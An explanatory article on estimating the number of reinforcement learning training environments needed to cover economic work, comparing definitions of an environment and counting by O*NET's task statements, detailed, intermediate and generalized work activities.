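# Counting reinforcement learning environments with O*NET: task statements, detailed, intermediate and generalized work activities

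## What a training environment is and why people count them by occupational tasks

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a piece of work, a program scores the attempt, and the training software changes the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Language models that do office work or programming make their attempts in environments, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program with some files in it or a code repository with a bug. AI companies build and buy these environments in large numbers, and some people in the industry aim to cover all the computer work in the economy. To estimate how many environments that would take, one can allow one for each entry in an existing inventory of human work. The obvious inventory is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The estimate depends heavily on how one defines an environment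 and which entries one counts.

### The training loop

Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, questioned 18 people at environment startups and AI labs, nine in calls and nine in writing. In their account, training begins with a prompt that gives the model an objective, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes. The model then attempts the task, which can take many steps of opening files, running commands, reading the output and choosing what to do next. A grader, usually an automatic test or another language model applying a rubric (a written list of criteria), scores the attempt. The training software uses the scored attempts to reinforce successful strategies by updating the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour.

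A single attempt gives little information. Algorithms such as GRPO, a common choice for language models, compare several attempts at the same prompt. If two of eight attempts pass, the update makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in those two. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the results don't differ, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. Several interviewees therefore told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A lab might also discard a prompt once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Each prompt is useful for only part of a training run, so teaching a model any kind of work takes a supply of prompts of varying difficulty.

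Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions open to the model (running code, clicking buttons, searching documents) and the surrounding context that determines what those actions do, such as a file system or the state of a simulated application. A graded task is one prompt and its grader, and it runs inside an environment. People in the industry usually call this a "task", which means something different in O*NET.

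A code repository is a simple example. The environment provides an operating system and the tools for working with the code. The graded task specifies a saved version of the repository in which some tests fail, and the grader reruns the tests after the model makes its changes. Other environments are application replicas, which imitate a software product. In a replica of the Airbnb website, the model can click on elements and type into fields, and a graded task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. In a replica of Excel, a graded task might be to make a pivot table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. Barber and Denain also mention a replica of the Bloomberg terminal, a data service for finance professionals, with graded tasks about companies' five-year growth rates.

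One environment can supply both easy and hard graded tasks, because the wording of a prompt can affect difficulty as much as the setting does. The data company Turing built Calendar Gym, an environment for scheduling meetings in which the model sees only part of other users' calendars. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), the model succeeded roughly 90% of the time when the prompts named calendars by their identifiers, and roughly 40% when the same prompts described the calendars in ordinary language.

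### Worlds, apps and tasks

Brendan Foody is chief executive of Mercor, which sells training data and environments to AI labs. In the Sequoia Capital talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he divides an environment into worlds, apps and tasks. A world consists of the messages, documents, slides and spreadsheets that a real project or company would have accumulated. Apps are application replicas that closely copy popular products such as Salesforce or Microsoft 365. Tasks are prompts with their verifiers, or graders. In Barber and Denain's terms, a world and its apps make up the environment, and Foody's tasks are the graded tasks that run in it.

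In Foody's example, lawyers from large firms wrote out a scenario from a project they had worked on. They outlined its data room, the shared store of documents in a legal transaction, down to individual emails and file sizes, and AI models helped fill in the contents. The contents appear in replicas of Google's office programs. One prompt is a request to compare the maximum total liability of an oil tanker company under a petroleum statute with that of an energy company. The answer depends on the documents in the data room, and a rubric lists what an accurate answer contains.

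The same apps can serve quite different professions. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Agents*, describe the Mercor dataset from which the legal example comes. It has 33 worlds: 10 in investment banking, 11 in management consulting and 12 in law. To make each one, a team of professionals took roles such as partner or analyst and carried out a project over 5 to 10 days. The worlds contain 166 files on average. Every world has the same nine applications, among them mail, chat, spreadsheets and presentations, and two of the banking worlds add applications for financial data. A lawyer's world and a consultant's world therefore share their software and differ in their files and in what the graders look for. (APEX-Agents is a benchmark, a set of tests for models, but as Barber and Denain note, the same environments can serve for testing and for training.)

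Other vendors start from other parts. Ooak, in Paris, starts with records. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, reports that about 70 organisations have licensed data to the company, and that it reconstructs workflows from their emails, chats and project files. For instance, it can link an inventory order to the record of whether the goods reached the warehouse. Plato, in San Francisco, starts with the job. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*, it pays professionals in fields such as accounting and human resources to rebuild their own jobs as simulations that include both the software and the tasks. Another vendor might sell the same simulated job as a world or as a few hundred graded tasks.

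### Why "environment" has no fixed size

In older work on reinforcement learning, an environment was small and had a clear boundary. *The ultimate guide to RL environments* (Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook example of CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. The program that controls the cart receives four numbers, pushes left or right, and earns one point for every step that the pole stays up. Balancing the pole is the only task in CartPole, whereas people do thousands of different tasks in a spreadsheet.

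The number of graded tasks per environment varies accordingly. Barber and Denain report that a replica like the Excel clone might support hundreds, while a coding environment more often holds just one. They attribute the difference to cost. Setting up a repository in a given state is relatively cheap, so a builder can make a new environment for every bug. A faithful replica of a complex product is expensive, which gives whoever pays for it a strong incentive to reuse it. *EnvFactory* (2026), a system that generates environments for training models to use software tools, falls in between, with 2,575 training tasks across 85 environments, or about 30 per environment. So does APEX-Agents, with 8 to 20 graded tasks per world.

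People also use the word "environment" differently. Some people in Barber and Denain's field mean a single container (an isolated package of software) with one graded task, and others mean a collection of containers with many tasks. Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) uses the narrow sense and estimates that a billion dollars could buy 100,000 to 10 million environments. It adds that builders would probably make them in batches, with one piece of labour yielding many similar environments. Such a batch is closer to what Barber and Denain call an environment. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public hub for environments, uses the word to cover the task, the harness through which the model acts, and the grading rubric, according to Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*. Kolavi and colleagues built the same environments in six software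 frameworks and found that the boundary of an environment differs between frameworks. They call the boundary "a design choice, not a standard".

Published counts are hard to compare for this reason. Kolavi and colleagues illustrate the field's growth with figures from AI developers: roughly 20 general-domain tasks for Alibaba's model Qwen3, 20,000 parallel environments for Qwen3-Coder, hundreds of thousands of environments for MiniMax's M2.5, and "million-agent environments" for Qwen3.5. These figures do not form a series, because the Qwen3 figure seems to count kinds of work, whereas parallel environments are copies that run at the same time. For example, a training step with 64 prompts and eight attempts at each needs 512 running copies, which could all be of the same spreadsheet replica.

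Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, offer a stricter definition. For them an environment is an executable set of rules, which they write as

E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y).

Here S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions open to the model, and T the rule by which an action changes the state. O is the set of possible observations, Ω the rule that produces an observation from a state, and Y the set of signals returned, such as test results. A task x = (g, c, ρ₀, v) consists of a goal, constraints, starting conditions and a verifier. New goals or starting conditions give new tasks in the same environment, and only a change in the rules gives a new environment. Under their behavioural criterion, two environments count as one if every model in the comparison, acting for a fixed number of steps, would produce identical distributions of observations,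 actions and signals in both, even if the underlying code differs.

Under these usages, APEX-Agents contains 480 environments if each graded task counts as one, and 33 if each world does. Under Zhang and colleagues' strict definition it contains perhaps two, provided that the files in a world count as starting conditions, because 31 worlds share one set of applications and the other two have a larger set. The counts differ by a factor of as much as 240. The strict definition is precise, but it leaves out much of what a builder has to make, because it assigns the files and graders to the tasks. For estimating cost, counting settings and graded tasks separately is safer.

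### Why people want a count

In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody says that the leading labs have to cover all the worlds, apps and tasks in the economy to automate everything that people do on a laptop. According to *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), OpenAI reportedly expects the entire economy to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine". An earlier essay, *The Economy will Become an RL Environment Machine* (Foody, 2025), explains the economic reasoning using the example of taxes. Individuals and businesses pay to file taxes millions of times over, while teaching a model to file them is a fixed cost, paid once.

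If that is right, covering the economy is a finite project, and a count of environments would help estimate its cost and duration. The cost is roughly the number of environments times the cost of building one, plus the number of graded tasks times the cost of each. The duration is the number of environments divided by the rate at which the industry can build them. It matters for forecasting automation whether the cost is a few years of a large lab's budget or many times that.

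However, the fixed cost may not stay fixed. Foody's essay describes a project in which 100 people looked for mistakes by an AI agent using a software tool. At first all of them found mistakes easily, but six months later only 20 still could. Mercor then gave the agent more tools and assignments that would take a person over ten hours, and all 100 could find mistakes again. Foody tells the story to show that demand for human teachers will last. It also suggests that a count holds only for a given set of tools and a given length of assignment.

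### Occupational tasks and graded tasks

Counting environments by occupational task requires a list of the economy's work, and O*NET is the most obvious one. The US Department of Labor funds it through a grant to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. The database records the knowledge, skills, abilities and activities that each occupation requires. It describes work at four levels, from about 19,000 task statements, each a sentence about one duty of one occupation, up to 41 very broad generalized work activities. It is also current, with updates for 208 occupations in the newest release, 31.0.

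Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026) calls O*NET the standard tool for breaking jobs down into tasks, and lists uses that range from estimating how many American workers language models might affect to designing benchmarks of knowledge work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink argue that reinforcement learning fits an occupational task list better than earlier approaches to AI did, because it is also about completing tasks. They had language models rate how feasible it would be to build an environment for each of 17,951 task statements. Of the statements with a valid rating, 43.9% scored zero because the work requires a body, so a count of software environments would have to leave them out.

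A task in O*NET, though, is a standing duty that people in an occupation perform repeatedly in different circumstances, whereas a graded task is a single assignment with fixed data. For example, one graded task in APEX-Agents is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio to two decimal places, using a share price in one file and earnings in another. By contrast, one O*NET task statement for computer and information research scientists is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." Epoch AI quotes this statement to show how vague even the finest-grained entries in the database are, and no number of graded tasks would cover everything it describes. Owning 19,000 graded tasks would not mean that a lab had covered the roughly 19,000 O*NET task statements, since all of its graded tasks might concern spreadsheets.

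The more serious difficulty is that O*NET sorts work by occupation and purpose, while environments differ in their software, starting data and graders. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the example of drafting written correspondence, which is routine and follows templates for a legal secretary but is strategic and high-stakes for a chief executive. A list by occupation has two entries here. A list by software may have only one, since both people can write in the same mail program. A list by starting data and graders has at least two and possibly many more, because a chief executive's letter to shareholders and a letter to a regulator call for different files and rubrics.

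Mismatches also occur in the other direction. The research scientist's duty of analysing problems could cover any number of code repositories, each with its own tests, while a single spreadsheet replica can serve bankers, consultants and lawyers, as it does in APEX-Agents. Moving between the four levels makes the entries broader or narrower but does not regroup them by software, data and grader, so there may be no level at which one entry matches one environment. An estimate that allows one environment for each entry therefore relies on the assumption that a model which has practised part of an entry's work can manage the rest. This assumption also matters to vendors because, as Shao points out, labs may buy less training data for a kind of work if their models already carry over skills from similar work.

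## How O*NET's four levels of work description are built and linked

Different people built O*NET's four levels, at different times and for different purposes. Occupational analysts write the task statements for one occupation at a time, and workers in that occupation rate them. A consortium of consulting firms wrote the generalized work activities (GWAs) in the 1990s so that any two occupations could be compared. The detailed work activities (DWAs), which began as phrases for resumes and job advertisements, came later to fill the gap between task statements and GWAs, and the intermediate work activities (IWAs) came last. None of these projects aimed to make the entries equal in size, so the number of entries at each level depends partly on editorial decisions.

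### Task statements

O*NET replaced the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, whose 1991 revision described over 12,000 titles. Analysts compiled the Dictionary by visiting work sites, interviewing and observing workers, and writing a description of the duties under each title, according to *The Content Model* (2010), part of the US National Research Council's review of O*NET. Critics objected that such descriptions gave no common language for comparing jobs. O*NET's designers responded with broad activities that apply to every occupation, but O*NET has also kept statements specific to one occupation.

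An occupation in O*NET is broader than a job. The Council's example is the commercial aircraft pilot, an occupation that includes jobs with different aircraft and kinds of employer. A task statement has to fit every job in its occupation, which is one reason it is worded generally. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so a duty shared by two occupations appears twice. Release 31.0 of O*NET's _Task Statements_ file has 18,838 statements.

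Analysts draft new statements from workers' comments in surveys, research into new technology, and information from professional associations. In the data dictionary for release 30.3, O*NET (2026) describes a separate list of 328 "emerging tasks", new or revised statements awaiting a future survey. One, for exercise trainers, is about adjusting workout programs for injuries or sore muscles. Some emerging tasks come from a newer process that combines AI with human experts. According to O*NET's _Content Updates Since Release 4.0_, this process produced statements about drones for 55 occupations in release 29.3.

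The ratings come from people who work in the occupation or, for some occupations, from experts on it. They give each statement three ratings:

- relevance, the percentage of respondents who say that the task is part of their job
- importance, on a scale from 1 to 5
- frequency, in seven categories from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more".

For example, all 66 respondents in one transport occupation rated one task statement as relevant. Its mean importance was 4.84, and about 83% performed the task daily. The U.S. Department of Labor's _O*NET Justification Appendices_ state that answering is voluntary and takes 30 minutes on average. Fewer people now respond, so the programme has enlarged its samples of businesses and made more use of occupation experts, according to the department's _Supporting Statement for O*NET Data Collection Program_ (2024).

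O*NET uses two of the ratings, relevance and importance, to sort statements into core and supplemental. A core statement has a relevance of at least 67% and a mean importance of at least 3.0. All other rated statements are supplemental. A task that 90% of workers perform but rate at 2.5 for importance on average is supplemental, and so is one that only 40% perform, even if they all rate it at 5.

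O*NET's public website converts importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100, on which 3.0 becomes 50. The O*NET OnLine page for _Human Resources Managers_ lists 23 core statements, scored from 55 to 92, and three supplemental ones, the highest scored at 46. The total of 18,838 includes both categories. Building environments only for core statements would mean 23 for this occupation instead of 26.

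The categories measure how central a duty is to an occupation, not how much work it involves. Two human resources statements are both core and each count once, but "Identify staff vacancies and recruit, interview, and select applicants" covers a whole hiring process, while "Conduct exit interviews to identify reasons for employee termination" covers one kind of conversation.

### Detailed work activities

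The DWAs grew out of a list that the state of Oregon made to help people identify their skills and find matching occupations. *Labor Exchange Skills Project* (Dietrich, Hendrickson-Larson and colleagues, 2002) describes how that list became a national database. Oregon's roughly 2,000 statements predated O*NET, and analysts found gaps when they compared them with O*NET's tasks. A professor in Illinois therefore had graduate students read the task lists and add statements. The combined list had about 4,400 statements, many of them unclear, duplicated or linked to a single occupation.

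Three part-time analysts, together equal to about one full-time employee, revised this pool of statements between October 2000 and June 2002. They mainly intended the statements to help applicants write resumes and employers describe vacancies. Each statement had to apply to several occupations, relate to O*NET's existing categories, describe a meaningful part of the work, and make sense on its own. It also had to be narrower than a generalized work activity and broader than a task.

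The analysts merged statements with similar meanings and looked for wording that combined several actions or objects, such as "weigh, measure, and mix ingredients," which they marked as too broad. They then reviewed the task lists of 974 occupations and decided which statements applied to each. They started with 18,740 links between statements and occupations, deleted 5,574 and added 19,588, leaving 32,754. About 60% of the final links were therefore new. A full-time employee has about 440 working days in 21 months, which allows less than half a day per occupation for all of this work, including the editing.

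The team ended with 4,900 statements, but the published database contained only the 2,345 that were linked to more than one occupation. The other 2,555 were linked to one occupation or none. This requirement suited the project's purpose, because a statement can help somebody move between occupations only if it applies to both. It is less suitable for counting environments, since specialised work can lose its own entry and remain only as part of a broader one.

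O*NET adopted the results as its first DWAs. O*NET's _Summary Report_ (2003) presents them as a level between the GWAs and the more detailed tasks. For the next decade they remained a supplement to the main database, and O*NET's _Supplemental Database Files_ page records updates in 2008 and 2011. During this period, O*NET linked DWAs to whole occupations. Dietrich and colleagues had recommended linking them to individual tasks, but O*NET left that for later.

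North Carolina State University and the National Center for O*NET Development rebuilt the DWAs in 2014 to bring them up to date and make them more useful for career exploration and human resources work (Hansen, Norton and colleagues, 2014, _O*NET Work Activities Project Technical Report_). Release 18.1 of the database then added three files, one that lists the IWAs, one that places each DWA under an IWA, and one that links the DWAs to task statements.

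Workers supply most of O*NET's ratings, but analysts made the links in the sample that O*NET prints in its data dictionary. If two statements share a DWA, someone has judged that they describe similar work at a level of detail useful for career guidance. These projects did not set out to measure whether practice at one task would improve performance at the other.

### Generalized and intermediate work activities

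The GWAs are older than the DWAs and come from a project that completed a prototype of O*NET in 1996. According to the National Research Council, the project's developers reviewed earlier research that described jobs by general activities instead of specific tasks. They organised the results around a model of the worker as a processor of information, with four broad categories: taking in information, thinking about it, producing output, and interacting with other people. They defined 42 activities within these categories, and O*NET has kept 41 of them.

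The developers defined GWAs as the underlying behaviours that make up tasks, not as large tasks. The Council gives an example from sport, where "throwing a ball" might be a GWA. Many tasks in sport involve throwing a ball, but each involves other things too. A baseball pitcher also has to process information about the batter. On this definition, a task normally involves several GWAs, and each GWA is part of a great many tasks.

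The Council called the scholarship behind the list detailed and comprehensive but found the results ambiguous. It asked why "Repairing and maintaining mechanical equipment" should count as a GWA rather than a task or a skill. It thought many of the activities were so abstract that workers might struggle to relate them to their own jobs. It cited "Making decisions and solving problems" as an example of an activity that is very difficult to specify concretely.

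Workers or experts rate every GWA for every occupation in the survey, once for importance and once for the level at which the occupation requires it. _O*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates_ (Crawford, Reeder and colleagues, 2021) revised the written examples that show respondents what different levels mean. Release 30.3 has 73,308 rows of these ratings, one for each combination of 894 occupations, 41 GWAs and two scales. O*NET therefore gives each occupation a profile across all 41 GWAs instead of selecting the ones that apply. Human resources managers, for example, have an importance score of 5 out of 100 for repairing mechanical equipment.

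IWAs are groups of DWAs. For example, the IWA "Study details of artistic productions" includes the DWAs "Review art or design materials" and "Study details of musical compositions". Each IWA belongs to one GWA, which in this case is Getting Information.

The GWAs were originally defined as components of behaviour, so several can contribute to the same piece of work. The hierarchy also uses them as headings and places each DWA under just one, which fits poorly with that definition. For example, someone who works out how many people a building site needs will gather information, use a computer and make a decision, but the hierarchy lists this activity under a single GWA.

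### How the entries link, and how many there are

O*NET's _GWAs to IWAs to DWAs_ file gives each DWA exactly one IWA and each IWA exactly one GWA, so the structure is a tree from the DWAs upwards. A DWA has several task statements, but a statement can also have several DWAs. Release 31.0 of O*NET's _Tasks to DWAs_ file has 24,087 links between statements and DWAs.

| Level | Number of entries | Link to the level above | Average number beneath each entry |
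|---|---|---|---|
| Task statement | 18,838 (release 31.0) | One or more DWAs | None |
| DWA | 2,087 (release 30.3) | One IWA | 11.5 links to statements |
| IWA | 332 (release 30.3) | One GWA | 6.3 DWAs |
| GWA | 41 | None | 8.1 IWAs |

Dividing 18,838 statements by 2,087 DWAs gives about 9, but the average DWA has 11.5 links. The figures differ because a statement with two DWAs appears under both. Each statement has about 1.28 links on average. If every statement has at least one, then 5,249 of the links are second or further ones, and at most 28% of statements can have more than one DWA. Most statements therefore have a single place in the tree. (The 11.5 combines links from release 31.0 with DWAs from release 30.3. Using 30.3 for both gives 11.4.)

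A task statement linked to several DWAs can fall under more than one GWA. In O*NET's sample data, one statement for adult education instructors has two DWAs, one under the GWA for monitoring processes, materials or surroundings and the other under the GWA for judging the qualities of objects, services or people. Anyone who sorts statements by GWA has to count this one twice, split it between the two GWAs, or choose one of them.

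The average of 8.1 IWAs per GWA is calculated over all 41 GWAs. O*NET's _GWAs to IWAs_ documentation specifies that every IWA has a GWA, but not whether every GWA has an IWA. If some have none, the average for the others is higher. The IWAs are probably spread unevenly anyway. The identifier of the IWA "Develop public or community health programs" ends in n, the 14th letter, which suggests that its GWA has at least 14 IWAs.

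DWAs vary in size too. Singulariki, a website that republishes O*NET data, lists 18 task statements from 12 occupations under the DWA *Estimate technical or resource requirements for development or production projects*. At least one occupation must therefore contribute more than one statement, so a DWA can group similar duties within an occupation as well as across occupations.

### An example: estimating labor requirements

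The DWA "Estimate labor requirements" is smaller than average. Singulariki's *Estimate labor requirements* page, which uses release 30.3, lists five statements from five occupations:

- Construction managers determine how many workers to send to building sites.
- Supply chain managers determine the staff and equipment needed to load, unload, move or store materials.
- Administrators of preschools and daycare centres draft programme schedules and use them to estimate staffing and facilities.
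- Human resources managers prepare forecasts of employment needs.
- Compensation and benefits managers do the same.

The last two statements are identical except that one has "personnel forecast" and the other "personnel forecasts". They are separate entries because O*NET treats the two kinds of manager as separate occupations. The other three statements differ more. A forecast for a building site depends on the construction schedule and the trades involved, while one for a daycare centre depends on the programmes it plans to offer. Someone building environments could probably use one set of files for the two personnel forecasts, but would need different files for the rest.

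O*NET's own pages confirm that two of the statements are core duties. One is the human resources forecast, which has an importance of 63 out of 100. The other is *Determine labor requirements for dispatching workers to construction sites*, on O*NET OnLine's _Construction Managers_ page. A 2024 version of that page also gives it 63 and ranks it joint 14th of 25 duties. Newer data on Singulariki's page for the duty rank it sixth, with an importance of 4.3 out of 5, or about 83 out of 100, and about 80% of workers calling it relevant. The wording is the same in both, so the change presumably reflects a newer survey. A change that large could move a less important statement into or out of the core category.

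The IWA one level up is "Determine resource needs of projects or operations". Singulariki's page for it lists 77 occupations, among them roofers, butchers, restaurant cooks, electrical engineers and digital forensics analysts. The DWAs in this group cover materials, equipment and information technology as well as labor. Singulariki lists the construction managers' statement under the general DWA, although another DWA in the group, "Estimate construction project labor requirements", looks like the natural place for it. The analysts may have had a reason, such as a distinction between estimating a project and dispatching workers to it, but readers can't tell from the titles alone where a statement belongs.

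The top level is the GWA Making Decisions and Solving Problems. At this level too, O*NET could reasonably have chosen differently, because it defines another GWA, Estimating the Quantifiable Characteristics of Products, Events, or Information, to include determining the "time, costs, resources, or materials needed to perform a work activity". Estimating labor requirements fits that description well. The similar activity "Estimate costs for labor or materials" belongs to that GWA, according to Singulariki's *Estimate costs for labor or materials* page, which lists 12 statements from 12 occupations. A manager might estimate the number of workers and their cost in the same spreadsheet, but the two activities share no heading at any level of the hierarchy.

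The choice of GWA also affects how important the work appears. Human resources managers rate the importance of decision-making at 91 and estimating at 46. A researcher who used these ratings to decide which environments to build first would rank the personnel forecast much higher if the analysts had put it under decision-making than if they had put it under estimating.

### Why published counts differ

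Studies that use O*NET report 17,951, 18,796 or about 19,000 task statements. The full list has 18,796 statements in release 30.3 and 18,838 in release 31.0, and both totals round to 19,000.

The ratings file explains the lowest figure. Each rated statement takes up nine rows: seven for the frequency categories, one for importance and one for relevance. The file has 161,559 rows in release 30.3, so it covers exactly 17,951 statements. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's study covers the same number, so they seem to have used only statements with survey ratings. The other 845 statements have no ratings. They include some that analysts wrote for cardiologists, such as "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements." A study that weights tasks by importance or frequency has to leave these out or estimate the missing ratings.

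O*NET also changes its rules about which statements to keep. Before release 29.0, a statement stayed on an occupation's list if at least 10% of respondents called it relevant. Release 29.0 raised the minimum to 25%. According to O*NET, the change affected the 80 occupations that had new ratings in that release, as well as 466 statements in 228 other occupations. An estimate with one environment per statement would therefore have fallen by several hundred, although people were still doing the work. Such a rule is most likely to remove duties that only a minority in an occupation perform, and some of these may be specialised work that a model would need separate training to do.

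Other changes come from the regular updates. O*NET reports that release 31.0 revised task ratings for 205 occupations, and DWAs or their links for the same number of occupations. This added a net 42 statements and 237 links. The higher levels change less. Release 29.0 had 332 IWAs, according to O*NET's _IWA Reference_, and release 30.3 has the same number. Counts of DWAs can differ between sources. Singulariki's *What work is made of* page gives 2,083, four fewer than O*NET's file for the same release, perhaps because the site leaves out DWAs without usable statements.

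These discrepancies matter little for an estimate of environments. Moving from 17,951 statements to 18,838 adds about 5%, while moving from statements to DWAs divides the total by nine. The way O*NET divides work into occupations matters far more. As of its last classification revision, O*NET collected data on 923 occupations, with an average of about 20 statements each. At the same rate, the 12,000 titles in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles would have produced about 245,000 statements. Narrower titles might have had shorter lists, and many of the statements would have been near copies, like the two personnel forecasts. But an analyst counting one environment per statement from the older classification could have counted more than ten times as many environments for much the same work.

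## One environment for each task statement

One environment for each task statement gives the largest total of the four levels, 18,838 in release 31.0. The main argument for counting this finely is that every statement belongs to an occupation, and the occupation affects what counts as good work. A rubric for a legal secretary's routine letters would be of little use for a chief executive's correspondence. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give another example, "Prepare reports". A statistical assistant formats tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer has to weigh qualitative evidence and the views of interested parties. The two tasks would need different files and different graders, even though they are worded the same way.

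Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) chose task statements for a similar reason in *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Their database, WORKBank, compares what 1,500 workers want AI agents to do with what 52 AI experts think agents can do. They wanted duties with several steps that people would recognise as part of their jobs, rather than isolated activities such as "track goods or materials" or "translate information". It is hard for a worker to judge whether an AI system should translate information, or for a grader to judge the result, without knowing whether the text is a contract or a menu.

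Statements also have a practical advantage, because the survey ratings let an analyst leave out duties that are marginal or rare.

### Scoring how feasible each environment would be

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's RL Feasibility Index measures how easy it would be to build an environment for each task statement. They gave a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, one statement at a time with the title of its occupation, and had it score the statement using a fixed rubric. Under the rubric, Gemini must assume that training starts from a capable general-purpose model and allow for methods that could plausibly exist within five years, so the scores are partly forecasts.

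The rubric starts with a pass-or-fail test of whether someone can do the work mainly by digital means. Of the 17,893 statements with a valid score, 7,848 (43.9%) failed this test and received an index of zero. For each of the other 10,045, the model identified the main output and the likely obstacle to verifying it. It then scored eight dimensions from 1 to 10, writing a short justification before each score.

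| Dimension | Meaning of a score of 10 | Average among passing statements |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result with certainty | 5.2 |
| Simulability | The setting is already digital and cheap to copy | 5.6 |
| Observability | All relevant information exists in structured digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | Every instance of the task has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes a single step | 5.4 |
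| Feedback | Specific signals arrive at every step | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Code or commands are enough, without a graphical interface | 6.6 |
| Output | The task leaves a self-contained product to grade | 6.6 |

All eight dimensions have equal weight. If D is their average, the index for a statement that passes the gate is

RL feasibility = 100 × (D − 1) / 9.

A statement that scores 1 on every dimension gets an index of 0, and one that scores 10 on every dimension gets 100. The averages in the table have a mean of 5.69, which corresponds to an index of about 52, matching the average that Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink report for passing statements. The dimensions mostly rise and fall together, except for tool access, which varies largely on its own. A single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation.

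An occupation's index is the average score of its task statements, weighted by importance. The mean across 894 occupations is 29, and 47 occupations score zero. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score high because their instruments give immediate feedback and outcomes are easy to verify. Environments for such jobs would be simulators of control systems, so a count that starts from office software would miss them.

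Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the exercise with two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. Any two of the three models agreed on the physical gate for 94 to 95% of statements. Their scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 for statements and about 0.97 for occupations. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores, averaging 59.6 for passing statements compared with about 52 for the other two. Each pair disagreed about the gate on roughly 840 to 1,140 statements, but these disagreements largely cancelled out. The share that failed was between 42.8% and 43.9% for all three models, a difference of only about 200 statements. Because all three followed the same rubric, their agreement is stronger evidence that the rubric is clear than that it picks out the environments that would work.

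Comparison with an older index also indicates that an analyst can be much more confident about which statements are digital than about which digital ones suit reinforcement learning. Eloundou and colleagues estimated whether language models, with or without extra software, could halve the time a task takes. Across all occupations, the two indexes correlate at 0.91. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only statements that pass the physical gate, the correlation fell to 0.38, and with human ratings in place of a model's it was slightly negative. Most of the agreement between the indexes therefore comes from physical work. They measure different things, so the weaker correlation on digital work doesn't show that either is wrong.

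The index measures how feasible it is to build a software environment for a task statement, not how many environments the statement needs. A statement with a score of 70 might need one environment or fifty. Work that differs greatly from one instance to the next gets a lower score but probably needs more environments. The 10,045 passing statements are the ones for which a software environment is conceivable, and treating that number as a count of environments assumes that each statement needs exactly one.

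### Duties that appear more than once

Counting one environment for each task statement counts some work twice. O*NET has the same statement, "Identify security system weaknesses, using penetration tests", for both information security engineers and penetration testers. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, grouped O*NET's occupations into the broader categories of US wage statistics. Those categories put the two occupations together, so *GDPval* merged the duplicate entries and added their ratings. The entries remain separate in O*NET, although one simulated company network with known flaws could presumably train a model for both.

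The obvious remedy is to merge statements with identical wording. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to O*NET statements, and when several occupations shared a statement, they divided its conversations equally among them. One could likewise count half an environment for each of two occupations that share a statement.

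Identical wording is a poor test of identical work, though. Matching statements by wording would miss the two personnel forecasts described earlier, which differ by a single letter. It would also merge "Prepare reports" for the statistical assistant with "Prepare reports" for the chief sustainability officer, although the difference between those two is a main reason for using statements. Removing duplicates properly would require comparing the files, software and grading standards behind each pair of statements, which O*NET doesn't record.

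Supplemental statements, which fall short of O*NET's thresholds for relevance or importance, also count as one environment each, just like core statements. Patwardhan and colleagues did not distinguish between the two types when they calculated how much of each occupation's work is digital, and used the survey ratings as weights instead. But weighting by importance changes little. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found a correlation of 0.9995 between their weighted and unweighted scores for occupations. This is probably because O*NET's scale runs only from 1 to 5. Among human resources managers' duties, the most important core statement is rated about 4.7 and the highest supplemental one about 2.8, so the first weighs only about 1.65 times as much as the second.

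Whether to count supplemental duties depends on the purpose of the count. An environment for a duty that a third of workers perform may cost as much as one for a duty that all of them perform, so an estimate of the cost of complete coverage should include both, but they should not get equal priority in deciding what to build first. Actual use of AI is much more concentrated than it would be if it were spread evenly across the list. Ten statements are about 0.05% of the list, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier.

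### Statements that need several environments

The penetration testing statement also covers too much for one environment. Testing an online shop requires a copy of its website and database, testing a hospital's office network requires many simulated machines and user accounts, and testing a factory's control system requires simulated industrial equipment. An estimate with one environment per statement would count this duty twice because it appears under two occupations, and still leave out most of the settings where people do it.

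The same is true of many office duties. One statement for credit analysts is about studying borrowers' finances to judge how risky a loan would be. Shao and colleagues cite it as an example of complex work because it combines data analysis, risk assessment and a decision. The borrower might be a person with a credit report and two payslips, or a company with subsidiaries and several years of accounts. A bank might handle the first case in a scoring system and the second in a spreadsheet and a long memo. This statement counts as one environment, and so does one for marketing managers, "Compile lists describing product or service offerings", for which a folder of product information and a word processor could be enough.

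The feasibility scores suggest that broad statements are common. Variability has the lowest average of the eight dimensions, 4.4, on a scale where 1 means every instance is unique. A quarter of passing statements score 3 or less. A language model assigned these scores from a sentence and a job title, and they also reflect how much knowledge the task requires, so they can't be converted into a number of environments.

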